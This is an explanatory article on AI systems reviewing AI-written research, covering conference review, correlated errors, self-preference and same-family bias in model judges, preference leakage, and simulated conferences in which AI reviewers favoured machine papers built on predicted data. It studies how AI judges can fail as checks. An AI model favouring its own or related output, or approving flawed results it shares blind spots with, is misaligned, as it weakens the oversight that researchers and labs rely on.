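# AI reviewers judging AI-written research: shared biases, shared errors and hybrid human-machine review

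## How AI systems came to review research written by AI

In peer review, experts judge research before a journal or conference publishes it. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at a few large yearly conferences, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. Authors now use large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to do research and write papers, and reviewers use them to read papers and write reviews. The echo-chamber risk is that a model judging a paper written by a similar model may prefer it for its familiar style and overlook mistakes that the judging model would have made.

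### How a conference reviews a paper

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) followed the usual review sequence. Authors submitted full papers by 28 January. Reviewers looked through the abstracts and bid on papers they felt able to judge, and the organisers matched papers to reviewers. In its instructions to area chairs, ICML called for four reviewers per paper and at least three high-quality reviews. Reviewers worked alone and had a month to write their reviews. Reviewing is commonly double-blind. Under the call for papers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large venue, authors and reviewers do not see each other's names.

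Reviewers summarise the paper's claims, list its strong and weak points, recommend acceptance or rejection with reasons, and ask the authors questions. The authors answer in a rebuttal. ICML limited this exchange to three rounds of 5,000 characters each: the rebuttal, the reviewer's reply and a last response from the authors. The reviewers then discussed the paper with one another and with the area chair, out of the authors' sight. An area chair, who is a person or in some experiments a model, reads a paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection in a metareview. ICML told its area chairs to weigh the content of the reviews and not just average the scores. Authors learned the outcome on 30 April.

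In a September 2026 post, the ICLR program chairs distinguish between a paper's correctness and its significance, both of which reviewers judge. A paper is correct if convincing evidence supports its main claims, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify. It is significant if its finding is new, unexpected and important, which depends on the research community's taste.

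A group of reviewers who assess the same paper is a panel. The case for a panel over a single reader is partly that people know different things, and partly a matter of probability. Suppose each of two reviewers has a chance *p* of missing a certain mistake. If they err independently, both miss it with probability *p*². If their misses have a correlation ρ (0 for independent reviewers, 1 for reviewers who always miss the same things), the probability is

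*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Correlated errors are errors that two reviewers make on the same items more often than independent reviewers would. If each reviewer has a probability *p* = 0.4 of missing a mistake, two independent reviewers both miss it 16% of the time. When the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.5, both miss it 28% of the time. At ρ = 1 both miss it 40% of the time, the same rate as one reviewer working alone. Human reviewers also make correlated errors, because they have read the same textbooks and followed the same fashions. How large ρ is for AI reviewers is an open question.

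### More papers than experts

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The 2026 submissions were handled by 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs, or one area chair for about 14 papers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about double the year before.

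ICLR has grown even faster. Its 2026 edition had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers (ICLR, 2026). For the 2027 edition, whose decisions are due on 16 December 2026, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions at about 60,000 and shared a post saying that this exceeds all previous years combined. These claims come from social media posts, not an official count. If the figure is roughly right, three reviews per paper would mean about 180,000 reviews, before subtracting any papers rejected without full review.

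Much of the growth predates capable AI tools. The ICLR chairs attribute it to a fast-growing field in which newcomers outnumber experts, and say AI has since made the shortage of experts worse. They write that current systems can produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot understand or verify the main claims. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and a quarter of those were desk-rejected. For 2027 the chairs capped every author at 20 papers and limited new authors to one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors.

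### Machine text in papers and reviews

An AI-generated paper is one whose research and text come mainly from an AI system. An AI-assisted paper or review is written by a person with some text from a language model. The distinction matters when reading the available figures because most come from detectors, which classify prose and cannot show who designed the experiments. Pangram, a company that sells a detector, splits a paper into segments and reports the share that its classifier marks as machine-written.

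A year ago, Pangram scanned the reviews and papers for ICLR 2026, as Nature reported in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. Pangram classed 21% of 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. Of 19,490 papers, it classed 1% as fully AI-generated and found that 9% had more than half their text from AI. AI text was then much more common in the reviews than in the papers.

Comparable 2026 figures for papers are scarcer. In June, organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, said they would ask for evidence of substantial human engagement from 123 submissions, or 12.7%. The track requires people to write the text, so this share measures suspected rule-breaking in that track alone. Cruder signs have appeared in submissions to ICLR 2027. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 that contain blank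 placeholders or notes to replace invented results with real measurements, though it does not claim that AI wrote them.

The best current evidence on AI use in peer review comes from ICML 2026, which ran two policies side by side. One banned language models outright. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim and colleagues ran samples of the reviews through Pangram's detector, which classed 52.2% as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. Reviewers probably hand over less of the work than these figures suggest, since detectors often mark a human review as machine-written when a model has only polished it. Even so, in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted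 at least one forbidden use. The survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had already caught.

ICML also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random, and the choice of policy made almost no difference to outcomes. Acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. These results are reassuring about light assistance but are much weaker evidence about reviews that a model writes, because both groups contained many of them. Among the randomised reviewers, the share of reviews classed as human-written differed by only about 13 percentage points, and the score comparison is consistent with a difference of up to about 0.07 points in either direction. If the policy changed scores only in those 13 reviews out of every 100, each could have shifted by half a point without a detectable difference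 in the means. The experiment also did not compare machine-written papers with human-written ones, which is necessary to assess the echo-chamber risk.

Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers may take limited help from AI but must disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote themselves. The first reviews for ICLR 2027 came out in early November, and there is only anecdotal evidence so far of how well the policy works. In *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 collected complaints from authors, including Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin, who said that AI reviewers cannot tell a paper's ordinary limitations from fatal flaws.

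Models also criticise papers before any reviewer sees them. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on its Gemini models, gives authors private feedback on a draft, and ICLR (2026) offered it to submitters in September after similar programmes at other conferences. In a survey of ICML authors, 31% of respondents with experimental results said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments, which looks like a real benefit. ICLR does not share the feedback with reviewers, but a reviewer who gets help from a Gemini model may be using one closely related to the system that shaped the draft.

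### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is a large language model, or a system built on one, that reads a research paper and returns criticism, a score or both. It is one kind of AI judge, a language model that scores or compares any kind of output, such as chatbot answers or computer code. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of early attempts at AI review from 2023 and 2024.

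The simplest design needs no special training. The operator gives a general-purpose model the paper's text and the venue's reviewer guidelines, and asks for a review in the venue's format. Verma (2026) describes such an experiment in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. Verma's team gave six OpenAI models 137 anonymised manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one at a time, with prompts built from the association's guidelines. For each manuscript, a model wrote three reviews and gave scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including originality, impact and an overall recommendation. The team repeated this at several settings for how long the model reasons or how random its output is.

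Four of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini) accepted nearly every paper. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two thirds. The conference itself had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions, though the sample of 137 papers may contain a different share of good ones. All six models are now old, and the prompt set no target acceptance rate. People wrote the manuscripts years before language models could write papers, so the leniency cannot be a preference for machine text. An AI reviewer that gives a machine-written paper a high score may give every paper a high score, so a test for favouritism has to compare papers of similar quality from different sources.

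The three reviews per manuscript call for similar care, because running one model three times produces reviews that are likely to share the gaps in its training. Averaging them reduces the randomness of a single run but does little to lower ρ.

### Four claims inside the echo-chamber risk

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share training data, design or ancestry, such as Alibaba's Qwen models or Anthropic's Claude models. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Same-family preference is a judge's tendency to rate output from other models in its family above equally good output from models outside the family.

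The echo-chamber risk combines four claims, and each needs its own test.

1. AI judges favour their own family. To test this, researchers give the same set of outputs to judges from several families and check whether each judge is kinder to its relatives than the other judges are, with quality held equal.
2. AI reviewers favour machine writing, whichever model produced it. Here the comparison is between human and machine versions of the same content.
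3. Different models share errors. One test uses a seeded error, a known mistake that an experimenter places in a paper to see whether reviewers find it. If two models both miss such mistakes more often than their separate miss rates predict, their errors are correlated.
4. Repeated rounds of writing and review amplify all of this. Testing it takes a loop in which a model revises a paper to please an AI reviewer, and some outside measure of whether the paper improves along with its score.

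Any of the first three can hold without the others. A Claude reviewer might score machine prose above human prose without favouring its own model family. Two models might miss the same faulty proof in a paper that a person wrote, with no favouritism involved. A reviewer might score papers by models from its own family generously and still find their mistakes. A bias in a single review also need not grow, for instance if authors never revise in response to it.

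The remedies differ as well. An organiser can counter same-family preference by picking a reviewer model from another developer. That does not address a general preference for machine-written prose, and it helps with shared errors only if the other developer's model misses different errors. If it misses the same ones, the check has to come from outside the models. One option is hybrid review, in which automated review and human expert judgement each have a defined part in the decision. At AAAI's 2026 conference, for example, every paper in full review received both automated and human reviews.

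At Agents4Science, a public conference held in 2025, AI systems were both the lead authors and the first reviewers. The concern for AI safety is mostly about research inside AI laboratories, which use models for a growing share of their own research and can produce more of it than their staff can read. Suppose a model reports that a new training method stops another model from deceiving its users, and a third model approves the report. If the model that wrote the report and the model that reviewed it both miss the same error, the laboratory may release a system based on a false result. Readers can object to a bad paper accepted by a conference, but an internal report may have no human readers.

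## Why a model scores text from its own family higher

Suppose a Qwen model reviews ten papers and gives its highest scores to two that other Qwen models wrote. The reviewer may have a same-family preference, or those two papers may be the best of the ten. If the reviewer had written one of the two itself, self-preference could also explain part of that paper's score. The scores alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

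Researchers trying to separate these explanations have mostly used short texts, such as chatbot answers, news summaries and solutions to maths problems. A research paper is much longer and often contains text that people have edited, and reviewers usually score it on its own rather than against one other text. The direction of the effects in these experiments is therefore a better guide to peer review than their size.

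### Changing the judge and keeping the candidate

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested same-family preference in four families of downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and a set of answers to 194 open-ended prompts. Every judge compared the answers from every pair of families on every prompt, once in each order, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed its own answers, so the experiment measures same-family preference without self-preference.

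An answer scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its final score is the average over the two presentation orders. The obvious test for bias compares the scores one judge gives to its own family's answers and to other families' answers. By this test, the Qwen judge is heavily biased, since it gave Qwen's answers 0.620 on average and the others 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge is fair by the same test, since it gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, a difference of −0.004.

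However, Qwen's answers were also the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest, so even an unbiased Qwen judge would have put Qwen's answers first. Across the four families, the naive figure correlates at 0.95 with the general strength of a family's answers, so it mostly measures quality.

A little algebra shows where the confusion comes from. Write the average score that judge *j* gives to candidate family *c* as

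*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*).

Here *b*(*c*) is the strength of family *c* as rated by the whole panel, and *g*(*j*, *c*) is any extra support that judge *j* gives to *c*. The *b* terms sum to zero over the four candidates. The *g* terms sum to zero over the candidates for each judge, and over the judges for each candidate.

Take a family *f*. Its own judge gives it 0.5 + *b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*). Because the terms sum to zero, the same judge gives the other three families an average of 0.5 − [*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)]/3. Subtracting one from the other leaves

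naive figure = 4/3 × [*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)],

which still contains the quality term *b*(*f*). Now keep the candidate fixed and change the judge. The other three judges give family *f* an average of 0.5 + *b*(*f*) − *g*(*f*, *f*)/3. The quality term appears on both sides and cancels:

corrected lift = 4/3 × *g*(*f*, *f*).

Qwen's answers scored 0.620 with the Qwen judge and 0.544 with the other three judges. Yi's answers scored 0.497 with the Yi judge and 0.421 with the others. Both judges therefore favour their own family by 0.076. Qwen's answers are stronger than Yi's, which had exaggerated the Qwen judge's bias and hidden the Yi judge's.

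| Candidate family | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges | Corrected lift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.056 to 0.111 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.050 to 0.102 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.050 to 0.103 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.007 to 0.060 |

The lift across all four families is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues compared it with the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public chatbot ranking that relies on an AI judge. The lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps, although the two scales measure somewhat different things.

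The corrected estimate removes only the quality that the judges agree on, and Yi's answers may have real merit that the Yi judge rewards and the other three miss. To check this, the team asked people to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Two annotators agreed on 266 of the pairs. When the team added these human verdicts to a regression on the usable pairs, the coefficient for sharing a family changed only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. People did not see the extra merit either, though their verdicts are a rough guide to quality because the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

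The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. It stayed positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge cut it to 3.7 points. In 55.4% of cases, a judge picked a different winner when the answers changed places. Those cases count as ties, which pulls the measured lift towards zero. Among the remaining cases the lift was 21.1 points, but these come disproportionately from certain judges, so this is not a better estimate.

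The choice of judges changed many individual results. Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced panel of one judge from each family. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different outcome in 18.5% of comparisons (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Favouritism probably does not explain all of this, since any change of judges introduces different preferences and tendencies. Dropping one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using Gemma alone changed 58.3%, largely because it tended to choose whichever answer came first.

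These models date from 2024, but newer ones also show self-preference in an experiment with the same logic. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians and then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured themselves, including those whose answers the panel of models ranked near the bottom. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

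This is strong evidence that self-preference persists in current models, but it doesn't show why. If a model identifies a certain drug as the right treatment, it will recommend that drug in its own answer and then give high ranks to answers that recommend it. A bias toward its own writing style would produce the same ranking.

### The pull of familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An experimenter can run the same calculation on a finished text to measure how predictable it is to the model. Models in the same family share training data and design, so text from one tends to be predictable to the others. According to the familiarity account, a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to text that is more predictable to it, which raises the scores of text from its own family.

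Awuni and colleagues measured the log-probability each judge assigned to the tokens in every answer. The average per token was −0.69 when the judge and writer were from the same model family and −1.38 when they were from different families. These averages correspond to a probability of about 50% for a typical token in the same family's answers and about 25% in another family's.

The team then tested whether predictability could explain the same-family effect. In a regression that controlled for quality, length and style, the coefficient for sharing a family was 0.299, so a judge's odds of supporting an answer from its own family were about 35% higher. Adding predictability reduced the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, which corresponds to odds about 12% higher. More predictable answers also received more support in general.

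This result does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. In a regression of this kind, adding a variable can shift a coefficient even if that variable plays no part in the effect. A third factor could also be responsible. For example, if the models in one family all organise their answers clearly, this could make the answers both easier to predict and better. The measure of predictability also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. Awuni and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would make an answer more or less predictable without changing its quality.

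Rewriting experiments come closer to such a test. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as the difference between how often a model picks its own answer and how often a group of outside models picks that answer. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a single style. Self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the larger 70B version. Since the rewriting left the meaning largely intact, surface style seems to cause a good part of the bias. But rewriting changes more than predictability, so these results support the familiarity account without isolating familiarity as the cause.

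A judge can score text from its own family higher without knowing who wrote it. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference weakened slightly, by 0.094 places. Double-blind review is therefore unlikely to help, because it does not change the text's style.

### A regression with human scores

Another way to hold quality constant is to ask people to score the same texts. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers and summaries from nine models for 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each text on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models scored the texts as well. The researchers then fitted this equation to the judges' scores:

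judge's score = α + δ(*j*) + β(*j*) × human score + γ(*j*) × own + λ(*F*) × relative + η(*d*) + error.

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient γ measures self-preference. "Relative" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the text, and its coefficient λ measures same-family preference. The term δ measures how lenient a judge is overall, β measures how closely it follows the human scores, and η accounts for differences between the qualities being assessed. A judge that approves nearly everything, like several of the models in Verma's experiment with conference manuscripts, gets a high δ and does not look biased towards its family.

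In a simulated example with β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and the other terms at zero, two texts both have a human score of 0.5. The judge gives the text it did not write 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own text 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

In the real results, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own text higher than the human scores justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own text, mainly on faithfulness to the source material. The GPT and Claude judges favored text from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. This is roughly consistent with the four-family experiment, in which Llama had the smallest lift.

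The effects were also small in absolute terms, but most texts got high marks, so small differences decided the ranking. For example, the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.02, about the size of the self-preference.

The method relies on human scores, so if the annotators miss real differences in quality, the equation can count those differences as favouritism. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. The equation also assumes that people and judges have similar tastes in style and length. The findings still held when the team controlled for length and when it replaced the human scores with scores from other model families.

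### When the judge's own answer is better

Researchers can check answers to maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks without human scores. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers on such tasks with those of seven other models, focusing on cases in which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

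The strongest models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a maths problem in these cases, the solution was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the strongest Llama model. On the factual and programming tasks, the figures for the two models were between 81% and 89%. Models that solved more problems were also better judges of other models' solutions.

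When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong solution against a competitor's right one, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Most of a strong model's votes for itself can still be correct, because it is seldom wrong. For example, a judge might be right on 96 of 100 problems and its competitor right on the other four. If the judge chooses its own answer on all 96 and on three of the other four, then 96 of its 99 votes for itself are correct. But it has missed three of its four mistakes, and those are the cases that most need catching in peer review.

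This also helps reconcile a disagreement about model size. A larger model can have a lower average bias because it makes fewer mistakes, yet still favor its own answers when they are wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were less biased overall. Qwen's excess votes for itself fell from 41.7 points in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points in one with 14 billion. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers slightly less often than the outside models chose them, 52.3% against 54.5%.

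A judge's preference for its own wrong answers may have little to do with authorship. A judge that could not solve a problem may be equally bad at recognising a wrong solution from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

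With the control, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons and 16 models. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong maths answers 32.9% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. More of the bias remained in larger models. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, 19.3 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers.

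This is the strongest evidence against self-preference as a large and general effect. It is weaker evidence against same-family preference, because if some of the replacement answers came from models in the judge's family, the subtraction would remove favouritism towards the family too. It should also do little to reassure a conference, since a reviewer that accepts a false result because it cannot detect the mistake does as much damage as one that accepts it out of favouritism. Failing to detect the mistake then belongs among the errors that different models share.

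The two experiments also differ on whether reasoning reduces the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently and that Qwen models sometimes became more biased.

Other experiments suggest that many models do not have this bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score answers from 20 other models. The researchers then paired answers with nearly equal scores and compared how often each of the 20 models chose its own answer with how often it consistently chose one of two other models' answers over the other. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear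 bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias score, at +0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at −0.229.

The negative score for Claude seems to conflict with the experiment on medical questions, in which both Claude models favoured themselves. The models and questions differed, which may be enough to explain the discrepancy. The definition of equal quality may also matter. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, Claude will look biased against itself whenever it correctly prefers the other answer.

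Self-preference is weakest when the judge has little discretion. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark very short answers against the correct one. They counted how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other judges rejected it. The rate was 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and below 1% for the other three models tested. They also found no sign of same-family preference. A reviewer of new research has no answer key, so these results may apply more to easy marking tasks than to peer review.

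*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle risks to children, also found no strong tendency for frontier judges to score their own family more leniently. It compared the failure rate each judge reported for its own family with the rate it reported for other families. Like the naive figures for Qwen and Yi, this comparison doesn't separate bias from real differences in quality, so it could miss a modest bias.

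### Preference leakage

Many developers train a model, called the student, partly on text written by another model, called the teacher. A judge may then favour a student from a different company because its teacher was the judge itself or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The teachers then judged contests between the students. The team's measure keeps the student fixed and changes the judge, like the corrected estimate of same-family preference. Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of teacher *i*, and let *A*(*i*) be the average of the win rates that the two teachers in a contest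 give that student. The preference leakage score is

½ × {[*W*(*i*, *i*) − *A*(*i*)]/*A*(*i*) + [*W*(*j*, *j*) − *A*(*j*)]/*A*(*j*)}.

A positive score means that, on average, the two teachers rate their own students higher than the other teacher does. With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, so the effect can be large for some pairs of judges and absent for others.

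The bias also weakened as the judge and the teacher became less closely related. Li and colleagues measured this with students based on Mistral 7B:

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
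| Same family but different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

Training lineage mattered more here than a shared developer. The judge's preference was almost as strong when the judge was used to train a teacher, which was then used to train a new student. But two models with the same brand name from different generations showed little preference for each other's students.

The judges did not seem to recognise their students, because they did about as well as guessing when the team asked them to identify a student's answers. But the teachers had left a detectable trace, since a small classifier the team trained could tell the three sets of students apart 82.4% of the time. Part of the trace was in style and format. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%. The bias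 was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and larger on writing and programming. It also grew with the share of the student's training text that came from the teacher, with no clear safe level.

On a set of comparisons that people had already judged, changing the prompt barely changed the judge's error bias, which went from 17.8 to 18.3. Correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, but a conference would need its own suitable examples to do the same.

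Preference leakage makes it harder to choose an independent AI reviewer. Even if an organiser avoids the models that authors commonly use and picks one from another developer, that reviewer may have been trained on those models' output. The organiser would have to know where each model's training text came from to rule this out, and most developers do not publish that.

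## How AI reviewers score machine-written papers, and what repeated rounds do

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for bias in how models score whole papers. In *LLM-REVAL*, they simulated a conference in which models reviewed both human-written and AI-generated papers. A model then revised and resubmitted the rejected papers for up to six rounds.

### A simulated conference

The human papers were 100 ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten machine learning topics. ICLR had accepted 41 of them. For each human paper, DeepSeek-R1 used the same keywords to come up with an idea, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a competing paper based on it.

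In the latest version of the study, the reviewers are GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each model plays every role in its own run of the conference. Three simulated reviewers score a paper from 1 to 10, simulated authors reply, the reviewers score the paper again, and a simulated area chair adds a metareview and a score. The conference accepts any paper that averages 6 or more.

The team first tested the reviewers on 100 human-written submissions, half of which ICLR had accepted. GPT-5.5 matched ICLR's decision on 80% of them, Gemini on 78% and DeepSeek on 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The test was fairly easy because the rejected papers all had human scores of 4 or less and the accepted ones 6 or more, which left out the borderline papers where a small bias matters most.

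In the main experiment, all three reviewers gave the machine-written papers higher scores.

| Reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, machine papers | Score gap | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 0.33 | 47% | 56% | 9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 0.17 | 49% | 71% | 22 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 0.14 | 47% | 71% | 24 points |

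### How a small gap grows at the acceptance line

A gap of 0.14 on a ten-point scale sounds negligible, but acceptance depends only on which side of the line a paper falls. Suppose a bias adds δ to the score of every machine-written paper and the line is at *t*. The papers that benefit are those that would otherwise have scored between *t* − δ and *t*, so

extra share accepted ≈ *f*(*t*) × δ,

where *f*(*t*) is the density of scores at the line. The more tightly scores bunch around the line, the more papers a small bias carries across it.

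For example, if scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a bias of 0.15 raises the share of papers at or above 6 from 27% to 38%. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the same bias raises the share only from 42% to 46%.

In the simulated conference, the size of the score gap alone was a poor guide to its effect on acceptance. GPT-5.5 had the largest score gap but the smallest acceptance gap. Under Gemini, 71% of the machine-written papers scored at least 6 although their average was 5.79, so many of them probably scored 6 or just above it. A bias that shifted every paper's score equally would not produce this pattern, so the machine-written papers' scores must also have had a different spread.

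The acceptance figures are also imprecise. If the two sets of 100 papers are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 9-point gap runs from about −5 to 23 points. But the gaps of 22 and 24 points are clearly above zero.

Real conferences have limited space and do not accept every paper above a fixed average score. If a conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions, a machine-written paper that gets in because of a small bias takes the place of another paper.

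### What else could explain the gap

None of the experiments in the machine-written papers took place. Running them would have been slow and expensive, so Li, Gu and colleagues had the DeepSeek models predict the results. They capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the matched human paper, so that the machine papers could not win by reporting larger gains. But the cap does not prevent invented data from supporting every claim in a paper, whereas real data often include an exception that the authors have to explain. Cleaner evidence may therefore explain some of the score gap.

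The AI reviewers accepted between 56% and 71% of a set of papers with made-up data. Human reviewers who saw only the text might not have done better, since they rarely rerun experiments either.

The ideas also differed, because each pair of papers shared keywords but not a research question. A higher score could reflect a more appealing idea, neater results or more familiar prose. To test the effect of prose alone, the team had a model rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content and results. Rewriting 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is about as large as the gaps in the main experiment, so wording could account for much of them. The AI reviewers may have scored the rewritten prose higher because it was more familiar or because it was clearer.

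Same-family preference does not explain the gaps well. DeepSeek models wrote all the machine papers, so this preference could explain the gaps under GPT-5.5 and Gemini only indirectly, through preference leakage. The DeepSeek reviewer also showed no extra preference for papers from its own model family. Its gap was 0.17, slightly below the 0.23 average for the other two reviewers.

Li, Gu and colleagues tested whether the machine-written papers deserved their higher scores. They had 13 people trained in computer science judge 15 pairs of papers without knowing which paper a model had written. The judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine paper in 33.3%. Seven of the judges had reviewed papers before, and three had co-authored the study.

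These percentages come from only 30 judgements, two for each pair, which split about 17 to 10 with three ties. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The team also picked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had favoured the machine paper most, by about 0.8 points on average. The AI reviewers were most likely to have overrated the machine paper in those pairs, so little can be inferred from them about the other 85. The annotators also saw papers without figures, references or appendices, which may have hurt the human papers more. The check makes it unlikely that people share the AI reviewers' strong preference in those 15 cases, but it does not establish how much of the average gap is undeserved.

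### Other comparisons with human work

More human judgements are available for literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The participants compared pairs of anonymous drafts. They judged how well each draft covered the literature, supported its claims, organised the field and suggested new research, and which draft would be more useful overall.

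Experts judged the AI draft more useful overall in 208 of the 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts (23.0%). GPT-5.2 did best of the AI systems. The experts had instructions not to give too much weight to fluent prose, which probably helped the human drafts. Newer models may do better.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether AI judges ranked the systems as the experts did. Ordinary AI judges scored about 0.47, where 1 is an identical ranking and 0 is no relationship. They did worst when judging the organisation of the field and the suggestions for research, the qualities that depend most on expertise. This disagreement does not by itself show that the judges favoured machine writing, since they could also have misranked the AI systems relative to one another.

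Newer models also fall short of people on tasks done by the staff of Epoch AI, a research group. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the tasks, which include designing charts and planning research projects, and grade each result against the standard for human employees. In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met that standard. This finding concerns the quality of the models' work, not the scores an AI reviewer would give it.

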